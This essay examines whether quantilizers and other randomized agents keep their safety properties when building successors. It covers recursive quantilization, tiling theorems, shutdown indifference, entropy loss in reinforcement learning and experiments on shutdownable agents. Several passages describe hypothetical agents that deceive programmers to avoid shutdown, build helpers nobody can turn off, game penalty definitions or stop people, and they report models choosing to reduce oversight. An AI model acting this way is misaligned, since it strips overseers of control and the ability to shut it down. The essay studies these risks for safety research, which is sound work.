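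A quantilizer tends to avoid improbable outcomes, even good ones. According to Arbital, it will probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo.

### Does the cost bound already make quantilizers stable?

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor accompanied by *Infrafunctions Proofs*, presents worst-case planning as the way to make a quantilizer stable. One commenter replied that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the bound on hidden harm holds. A plan that builds a very harmful optimizer must then have a very low base probability, since otherwise the average harm would exceed the bound.

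In the hundred-plan example, expected harm under the base distribution is at most 0.5 units. If plans that build a maximizer have a base probability of 0.1, they can do at most 5 units of harm each on average, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If their base probability is 0.001, they can do up to 500 units each on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses them at most 1% of the time. The quantilizer's expected harm from these plans is at most 5 units in both cases.

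This argument is sound about harm, but it doesn't show that the random rule survives. With a base probability of 0.1, the quantilizer still builds a maximizer every time, and the bound only ensures that the maximizer does little harm on average. By the commenter's own definition, a stable agent almost never follows a plan that gets around its safeguard, for example by making an optimizer that doesn't randomize. A designer might accept harmless maximizers, but only if the bound is true.

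The commenter thinks most of the difficulty is in justifying the bound, and that the essay obscures this. A simple base distribution over policies doesn't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from the rest, so these policies make up most of the top of the ranking. Suppose plans that build a maximizer together have a base probability of 0.1 and each do 5,000 units of harm. The true average harm is then at least 500 units, a thousand times the assumed bound. The quantilizer still builds the maximizer, because it calculates an expected loss of at most 5 units.

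Another participant had imagined a different base distribution, made up of what people do in a limited setting, such as through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so they can't rewrite themselves to stop being quantilizers. That action would have probability zero, and the agent would never take it. But people can write programs, so the distribution could still include creating a successor. The participant saw no reason why the agent would then favor a quantilizing successor over a plain optimizer.

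The agent may favor a maximizer as its successor. Suppose people build quantilizers worth 95.5 and maximizers worth 100, each with probability 0.05, and every other option is worth less. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 builds each kind half the time, while one with *q* = 0.05 always builds a maximizer.

The first commenter also doubted that anyone could know that a base distribution was safe. Measuring its average harm would require running the "safe" agent many times, which would inevitably sample its most dangerous behavior. Allowing only behavior that people have already approved would avoid this, but the commenter thought it would restrict the agent's abilities too much.

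As a best guess at a remedy, the commenter suggests drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and policies. The agent would assume a lower worst case for any plan that crosses a boundary. A set of utility functions can represent many such boundaries, so a maximin agent can work out, while planning, that creating a particular optimizer would be bad. The commenter also expects this agent to build successors that randomize as it does, because its randomizing follows from its worst-case calculation.

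The drawback of this remedy is that an agent that scores whole courses of events will count what people do as well as what its successors do. If people are about to do something that leads outside the boundaries, the agent has an incentive to stop them.

### Inheriting randomness but not its degree

A successor that draws evenly from plans 99 and 100 still chooses at random, but its leniency is 0.02 instead of 0.1. If one of those plans carries all 50 units of hidden harm, the successor's expected loss is 25 units, compared with at most 5 for the original quantilizer. A designer who checks only whether the successor randomizes will miss this difference.

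Drawing a successor at random can itself favor harder optimization. Suppose the base distribution contains a hundred successor designs, all equally likely. One always takes plan 100, another draws evenly from the top two plans, another from the top three, and so on up to a design that draws from all hundred. Designs that draw from fewer plans have higher expected utility, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 builds one of the ten designs that use at most ten plans. Nine of these ten designs still randomize. But the overall probability of plan 100 is now

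(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 0.29.

If plan 100 has all the hidden harm, the expected harm is 14.6 units, almost three times what it was when the quantilizer drew a plan directly. Taylor's limit still holds, but the base distribution is riskier because a design picked uniformly at random from the hundred chooses plan 100 about 5.2% of the time, compared with 1% when a plan is picked that way directly.

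Copying *q* exactly may not be enough either, because the successor also needs the right base distribution. If it reuses the original one, it draws from plans 91 to 100 again. If it uses its predecessor's choices as the base distribution, it draws from the top tenth of those ten plans, which is plan 100 alone. Two quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 chained in this way act like one with *q* = 0.01.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky says he wants a design with a stable mildness parameter, θ, that sets how hard the agent optimizes. If an agent with mildness θ builds another agent with mildness θ, that could count as a mild solution. Building a hard optimizer should not, even if it takes the first agent very little effort. He would also count the optimizing power of "daemons" toward the agent's own. Daemons are optimizers that an agent creates inside itself or in its environment, possibly as a side effect.

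For quantilizers, a designer could try to meet this demand by treating *q* as a limit on the whole chain of agents. If two agents build on each other's choices and their combined leniency must be 0.1, each could use *q* ≈ 0.32, since 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1. Each agent would have to know how much of the limit its predecessors had used and leave enough for its successors.

However, the best *q* can differ from task to task. Suppose a successor faces a hundred plans worth 90.1, 90.2 and so on up to 100, with hidden costs that again average at most 0.5. It can guarantee at most about 96.9, by drawing from the top 32 plans. If it copied *q* = 0.1, it would guarantee only about 94.6. A maximin agent would therefore do better to pass on the base distribution and the cost bound, and let the successor work out *q*. The designer then can't check the successor just by comparing its *q* with the original,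 because a much smaller *q* could reflect an easier task or a mistaken bound.

### Recursive quantilization

Demski proposed a system in 2018 that would repeatedly use quantilizers to choose better quantilizers. The revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, selects among question-answering systems, which are programs that can answer ordinary questions and also give advice on how to choose their successors. It works as follows:

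1. People supply a distribution over question-answering systems that they consider safe, and a way to score them.
2. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction of that distribution.
3. Systems from this draw supply the distribution and the scoring rule for the next round.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

Each system is judged using advice from other, independently drawn systems, never its own. Demski wants the process to improve its own standards while people's feedback continues to shape the starting point.

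Someone also has to decide how hard each round should optimize. Demski suggests keeping this parameter fixed or asking another question-answering system to set it, and has no better proposal. Demski therefore doesn't explain how successors would inherit the right degree of randomness.

Repetition also weakens the safety bound. If the probability of catastrophe is at most *c* under the safe distribution, it is at most *c/q* after one round. If every round divides the bound by *q*, the bound is *c/q*ⁿ after *n* rounds. With *c* at one in a million and *q* = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer limits the risk.

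Demski hopes each round might improve the system's ability to recognize catastrophes, so that later rounds add less and less risk. If each round added half as much risk as the one before, the total would stay below twice the risk of the first round. But Demski doesn't have an argument that the improvement would be large enough. A commenter suggests requiring each new system to have half its predecessor's chance of catastrophe, as judged by earlier systems, but one bad risk estimate could then undermine every later round.

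Randomness can itself cause harm in this process. If one draw selects a poor scoring rule, the next round uses it to select a poor system, which may then supply an even worse rule. Demski also argues that many other sets of values are as consistent as the intended one, so an unlucky draw could select one of those. Suppose only one system in 10,000 has the intended values, while one in 1,000 has values that are consistent but disastrous. A quantilizer strict enough to isolate the good systems needs *q* = 0.0001. The upper bound on the probability of disaster, *c/q*, is then 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

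The same commenter proposes sampling only systems close to the current one, so that only small changes have to be safe. But a small change can have large effects later. For example, a system might slightly alter its scoring rule in a way that makes it favor a successor with the opposite values. Demski ends up suspecting that quantilizers are the wrong starting point for this project.

### What tiling theorems show

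Researchers have also tried to prove that an agent will approve of successors like itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that the action will achieve a goal. Such an agent can't check every decision its successor will make, particularly if the successor is more intelligent, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't vouch for a successor that uses the same system. It could vouch for one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

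*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Neither construction would ensure that successors keep choosing at random, because a proof that the successor will achieve the goal is a pass-or-fail test, like a satisficer's threshold, and a maximizer can pass it.

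The same paper points out that the second agent is easier to trust if it only thinks and doesn't act. A quantilizer could therefore let its successor rank the hundred plans while the original program draws from the original base distribution. A biased successor could rank a harmful plan first, but the original program would still draw that plan at most one time in ten.

Demski and colleagues work with expected utility instead of proof, because the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow versions of updateless decision theory. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They assume fairness, meaning that only the policy's outward behavior affects utility. Any self-modifying policy then has the same value as one that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

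This result involves little real trust, because the agent decides everything in a single step. Demski and colleagues therefore also study an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to choose twice between a red and a green button, without remembering its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, although it would do better to force itself to press green both times.

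If the agent has no such coordination problems, and some further assumptions hold, it doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The agent can be unsure what it will do later, but it must know that the same decision procedure will choose, and it must estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also allow each modification to change only one response, which excludes replacing the entire program with a maximizer.

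The theorem's main limitation for random choice is that its agents maximize. Each agent knows that its later choice will have the highest expected utility. If it knows instead that it will draw at random from plans 91 to 100, it strictly prefers a modification that forces plan 100. The theorem shows that maximizing can persist, so a random draw that a designer adds to a maximizer may be removed.

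A similar theorem for maximin agents would be more useful, but "no strict preference" would still leave the agent free to change in ways that don't lower its guarantee. For example, the agent could pick a number from 91 to 100 at random and build a successor that always takes the plan with that number. Before the draw, each plan has a probability of one-tenth, so the guarantee is 90.5, the same as for a successor that makes its own draw. A maximin agent could therefore build this successor, even though it never randomizes. In the terms used earlier, "no strict preference" is enough for reflective consistency but not for reflective stability.

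Small practical advantages can also break such ties. The fairness assumption rules these out, because under it an agent's payoff can't depend on how it computes its choices. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that tiling results need an assumption of this kind. Real computers don't fully satisfy it. If the successor that always takes one plan runs slightly faster because it doesn't need a random number generator, the maximin agent will build that one.

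*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about estimating later choices. If the agent's estimate can be wrong by up to ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The paper then shows that, under certain conditions, the advantage of self-modification, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

A low average advantage from self-modification is weak protection against a permanent change. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and self-modification looks attractive only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. By round 1,000,000, this has happened seven times, so the average advantage is at most 0.000007, but the agent could have rewritten itself on any of those seven occasions.

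Demski is still working toward a further tiling theorem. *Coherent Care* acknowledges a drawback of updateless decision theory. The decision procedure has to come with a prior (the agent's beliefs before it observes anything), because the decision problem doesn't supply one. An updateless quantilizer would need to give its successors both a prior and a base distribution, and a poor choice of either could change the successors' behavior even if they kept the same rule.

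### Shutdown indifference

Research on shutdown shows how an agent can have a safety property that its successors lack. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study the shutdown problem that Thornley later took up. They combine two utility functions, one that rewards normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose an agent values normal work at 100 and shutting down at 40, and there is a one-half chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Its expected value is 70. By deceiving its programmers, it could reduce the chance of a press to 10%, but this would lower the value of its work to 90. Its expected value would then be 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent instead tries to get someone to press the button. The idea behind utility indifference is to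 make shutting down worth the same as normal work, here 100, so that the agent has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues also require the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, which indifference doesn't ensure. Suppose the agent needs a helper, and giving the helper a shutdown button lowers the value of the work by half a unit. Without that button, the agent expects 100 whether or not it is shut down itself. With it, the agent expects 99.5 if it keeps working and 100 if it shuts down, an average of 99.75, so it builds a helper that nobody can turn off. When someone presses the agent's own button, the agent shuts down as intended, but the helper keeps running. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

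Indifference doesn't extend to successors because the reward for shutting down depends only on what the agent itself does. A quantilizer's random draw has the same weakness if it covers only the agent's own choices. A bound on hidden harm can cover successors because it applies to all the harm an option causes, including harm later done by a new agent.

A designer could add a penalty for building successors that maximize. Soares and colleagues consider a similar penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons and find it generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still has an incentive to produce the forbidden result will look for ways around the definition. For example, if the penalty covers only maximizers, the agent could build a quantilizer with *q* = 0.0001, which takes plan 100 every time in the hundred-plan example.

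## What happens to random choice in trained models and in human practice

Language models already choose at random. At each step, the network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning, which scores attempts at a task and adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This tends to make the model's choices less random.

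### Why training for score reduces randomness

Reinforcement learning gradually raises the model's expected score, which is highest when the model always takes the best option. Under an idealized training rule called natural policy gradient, each step multiplies an option's probability by e^(*ηA*) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *A* is the option's advantage, or how much more it scores than the model's current average, and *η* is the step size. Suppose a model starts with an even draw from plans 91 to 100, each plan's score equals its number, and *η* is 0.1. The probability that the model takes plan 100 is 63% after ten steps and 99.3% after fifty.

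Researchers track this loss with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Choosing evenly among ten plans has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and always choosing the same plan has an entropy of zero. In the example, entropy falls to 1.50 bits after ten steps and 0.06 after fifty.

Real models show a similar decline. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on math and coding problems with checkable answers. When nothing was done to preserve entropy, it dropped sharply at the start of training and kept declining toward zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a search agent whose entropy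 fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The decline reinforces itself, because a model that rarely tries an option has little chance to learn that the option is good.

Cui and colleagues found that performance *R* closely followed the curve

*R* = *b* − *a* e^*H*,

where *H* is the entropy (measured with natural logarithms) and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. The models in effect exchanged randomness for score, up to a ceiling of *b* − *a* when no entropy was left. But Cui and colleagues note that researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns, so the relationship isn't universal.

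Training can raise entropy as well as lower it. To a first approximation, the change in entropy under the idealized rule is −*η* times the covariance between an option's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the options the model already favors also score well. If a model takes plan 99 99% of the time and plan 100 1% of the time, and training shifts probability toward plan 100, entropy rises until the two plans are equally likely and then falls. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested a covariance formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of models. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, and its median error for the size of the change was 12.7%.

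Some of the measured loss of entropy is a side effect of the training algorithm, not the reward. Common algorithms "clip" their updates, so that once a successful token's probability has risen by, say, 20% in one round, the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then rise to about 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that for distributions typical of language models, this upper limit reduces entropy, while the matching limit on decreases raises it. The effect remains even when the rewards are random. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies two more influences on entropy, the diversity of the training data and updates based on attempts by an older version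 of the model.

These measurements are also averages over tokens, so they don't show how evenly a model would choose among acceptable plans. Suppose the first of 500 tokens selects one of ten plans with equal probability, and that choice fully determines the other 499 tokens. The average entropy is less than 0.007 bits per token, even though the model's choice of plan is as random as the quantilizer's.

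### What entropy and divergence penalties preserve

Developers can add a term to the training objective that favors randomness. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the expected score. A divergence penalty instead subtracts *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from a reference distribution, such as that of the model before this training. If the reference is *D*, the best lottery under a KL penalty gives each option a probability proportional to

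*D(a)* × e^(*U(a)*/*β*).

Options with equal scores therefore keep the proportions they had in the reference model. An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so it preserves variety regardless of which options were common before.

Carey's warning about bonuses for humanlike options doesn't apply here, because the KL penalty contains an entropy term. This term makes the score concave in the probabilities of the options, so the policy with the highest score is a lottery over them.

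That lottery differs from the quantilizer's, however. In the hundred-plan example, with an even reference and *β* = 10, plan 100 has a probability of 9.5%, close to the quantilizer's 10%, but 37% of draws fall below plan 91. With *β* = 1, almost every draw comes from the top ten plans, but plan 100 alone has a probability of 63%. A designer who uses a KL penalty has to give up some of the protection against a flaw in plan 100 or often draw plans that the quantilizer would reject.

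An agent that judged its own lotteries by the penalized score would want to keep the randomness, as the maximin agent does. But the penalty is part of the training procedure, and a model trained with it may not value lotteries the same way. Developers may also omit the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that the KL penalty preserves entropy and keeps the model near a stable reference, but omits it because other studies found that it often had little effect on reasoning tasks or made results worse. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective and instead restricted updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. All these researchers want randomness mainly so that the model keeps finding better answers, so they have little reason to keep it after training.

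The loss of entropy is evidence of pressure from training, but it doesn't show that a model decided to stop choosing at random. The training algorithm changes the network's probabilities whether or not the model would approve, and the sampler is outside the network. Developers can make any model nearly deterministic by setting the sampler to always take the most probable token. Training pressure could remove a random rule even from an agent that had no wish to edit itself.

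### Training agents to choose at random

Training can also make agents more random if the reward favors it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested Thornley's proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained each simple agent on a single gridworld, a small board that the agent crosses one cell at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues then trained neural networks on many boards and tested them on new ones in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

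Each board contains coins and a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. It plays the same board 32 times in a row without any record of its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c/m*,

where *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant *λ* is below 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward. With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run 31 times would get about 20% of the normal reward for choosing it again and about five times the normal reward for switching. Without a record of its choices, it does best by choosing at random each time.

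Cullen and colleagues used 976 boards for training and 200 for testing, and kept every rotation and reflection of a test board out of the training set. They measured neutrality, the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is at most 1 bit when there are two lengths. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collected given the length it chose. The table shows the results on the test boards for two standard training algorithms.

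| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The random behavior carried over imperfectly to new boards. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.75. Agents trained to vary their choices were more useful than the others on the test boards but less useful on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness helped keep the agents from fitting the training boards too closely.

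Usefulness does not include the coins that an agent gives up by choosing a short run, which is the loss Thorstad objected to. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers a coin worth 4, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 3 on average, and one that always delays shutdown to get the long run collects 4, but both can have a usefulness of 1.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts that offered a better and a worse option for each of two lengths. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts about kinds of task that the training hadn't included. On these prompts, training lowered the average probability of choosing the long option from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both trained models almost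 always avoided the worse option of each length.

Another kind of problem let a model give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. This trade raised the expected score overall but lowered it for each possible length, so Thornley's theory implies that the agent should never make it. Training reduced the average probability of making the trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Both figures ended further from 50% than they began, so the models hadn't simply become more random about everything, but both were still far above zero. After training, the trade was the most probable option on fewer than 1% of prompts, so always taking the most probable option would hide most of this tendency, while sampling from the model's probabilities would reveal it.

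In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer and reduce oversight. Models with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for those trained to vary their choices. All the language-model tests used short multiple-choice prompts, and Cullen and colleagues plan to study agents in more realistic environments. The random choice also depends on an unusual reward. Ordinary rewards produced agents with no measurable neutrality on the same boards, so further training on an ordinary reward would probably gradually remove the behavior.

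The training also doesn't guarantee that successors will choose at random. In a comment on the later version, one of the researchers concedes that these agents would create subagents if that looked good enough for every possible length. The researcher adds that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would share the original's neutrality. Making a capable agent without that neutrality would probably require a new training process, and the original agent would then have to find a way to get its successor to do what it wants. These difficulties are a reason to expect copies at first, but they shrink as agents get better at training other agents.

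### How clinical trials protect a random draw

People can also undermine a random draw if they know its result in time to interfere. Randomized clinical trials assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups don't differ systematically at the start. But *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials* explains that staff who enroll patients and know which treatment comes next may exclude a patient they judge unsuitable for it.

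Suppose half the patients in a trial have a mild illness, from which 90% recover, and half have a severe one, from which 50% recover. The treatment does nothing, so 70% of patients should recover in both the treatment and control groups. If staff turn away half the severe patients whenever the next place is in the treatment group, two-thirds of that group will have the mild illness. About 77% of the group will then recover, and the treatment will seem to work even though nobody has interfered with the random sequence.

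Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until staff have committed to enrolling the patient. For example, they may have to register the patient with a central office before learning which treatment to give. Staff may still wish to choose the treatment, but they learn the assignment only after it is too late to exclude the patient.

In 1995 Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) in pregnancy and childbirth. According to a later review, *Interferon for the treatment of genital warts*, estimates of treatment effects were 41% larger on average in trials with inadequate concealment than in trials with adequate concealment. They were about a third larger in trials whose reports left the method unclear.

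Later work found smaller differences. *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials* cites an analysis by Wood and colleagues of 804 trials in 102 meta-analyses. In that analysis, a lack of concealment raised the estimates by 17% on average, by 9% for objective outcomes and by 31% for subjective ones. *Determining the efficacy and safety of acupuncture* cites a similar average of 18% (95% confidence interval 5% to 29%).

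These comparisons don't prove that staff subverted the draw in any particular trial. Trials with poor concealment may have other weaknesses that inflate their results. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* also found larger effects in physical therapy trials with poor concealment, but states that its analysis didn't separate out other sources of bias. The larger gap for subjective outcomes may partly reflect these other weaknesses, because staff can also influence subjective ratings after allocation.

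A designer could use the same method on an agent that would rather choose than obey a draw. The agent would commit to carrying out whichever plan a separate program had drawn, and only then learn which one it was. This works only if the agent can't withdraw afterward. Concealment protects a trial only until allocation, when the staff may learn which treatment each patient has, so trials also use blinding, which hides the treatment from patients or from those who assess them. An agent carrying out plan 93 will probably recognize it, so the designer needs another way to stop it from switching.

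### Hedging and commitment in the laboratory

Trial staff may never have wanted a random draw, but people in experiments on ambiguity can have a reason to hedge at first and lose it when they learn more, like the agent that wants to draw again after getting plan 93. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 157 people with a bag of 200 numbered cards. Sixty-six were red, and the rest were blue or yellow in an unknown mix that was the same for odd and even numbers. Subjects chose one color to bet on if the winning card was odd and one if it was even, and a correct bet paid €10.

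Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards gave 67 winning cards whatever the mix of blue and yellow, while betting on red for both gave 66. The two-color bet removed the ambiguity, much like Raiffa's coin. The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even and let subjects choose again. A subject told it was odd had a known 33% chance of winning with red and an unknown chance with blue.

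Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency by changing their original choice, and 26% violated consequentialism. Only 22 of the 51 had started with the two-color hedge. Of those 22, 17 switched to red and four kept their bet. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen the same hedge, only 10% switched to red. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects who stayed consistent had bet on red for both kinds of card from the start, so they had no hedge to switch from.

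The experiment is small, and subjects gave up only about 5 cents in expected winnings by betting on red. It shows that people who hedge often abandon the hedge when they learn which case they are in. But the subjects didn't know they would get a second choice, so it doesn't show whether people who foresaw abandoning the hedge would plan around that or commit themselves.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) had subjects choose between a bet on white from one urn, with a known 49% chance of winning, and a bet on green or yellow from another urn that held the two colors in an unknown mix. Some subjects could also commit to letting a coin decide between green and yellow. A third party would toss the coin, and the experimenter would place the bet it selected. This gave them a 50% chance of winning, and they couldn't have the coin tossed again.

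At first, 26% of the subjects who could take the coin bet did so. In a group that had watched a short video explaining why the coin gave a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, 67% took it. Kuzmics and colleagues also made a video that showed the bet after the coin had landed, when the chance of winning was again unknown. Among subjects who watched both videos, 55% took the coin bet and 23% bet on white. Other subjects saw similar videos but had to imagine a coin and place the bet themselves, and 58% of them bet on white. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that some people want a randomizing device because they can't make a random choice and commit to it to their own satisfaction. The difference between these last two groups supports this, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to compare them only after seeing the data, and each group had no more than 60 people.

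Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, found that people can use the random draw that determines their payment in an experiment to hedge against ambiguity. Subjects chose between a bag known to hold one red and one blue chip, with a prize of €10, and a bag of unknown composition, with a prize of €10.20. Among subjects who made a single choice, 50% preferred the known bag, giving up 20 cents of the prize to avoid ambiguity. Other groups made one choice for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, and a random draw decided which would count. Taking the unknown bag both times then gave an even chance of €10.20 whatever it contained. Only 25% to 29% of these subjects made the choices that revealed strict ambiguity aversion.

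Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the draw as protection. It made no significant difference whether the draw took place before the choices or after the chips were drawn, which counts against theories that rely on the order of events. A follow-up with 215 people, cut short by the pandemic, found no sign that subjects protected themselves by randomizing in their heads. In all these experiments, the experimenters applied the draw to choices that subjects had already made, so no subject had to act on the result. The experiments therefore show that people value a lottery that someone else carries out, but they don't test whether people would follow one they ran themselves.

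### Editing the random rule

None of these studies let an agent with a random choice rule edit that rule, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The closest is a control in the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in which the language models could make a later shutdown more likely without giving up any points. The trained Qwen model was close to indifferent, so it would sometimes change the odds when this lost it no points. The trained Llama model was reluctant to change them, even on other prompts where it would have gained by doing so. But both models could change only the probability of an outside event, not how they chose.

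Researchers could test this directly by training a model to draw evenly from ten acceptable plans, then giving it access to its own sampler settings. They would tell the model that one edit would replace the draw with the highest-scoring plan, and record how often it made the edit before a draw and after seeing the result. They would also have to check that the model could predict the edit's effect. Otherwise, a model that left the draw alone might be like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which doesn't foresee that its behavior will change.
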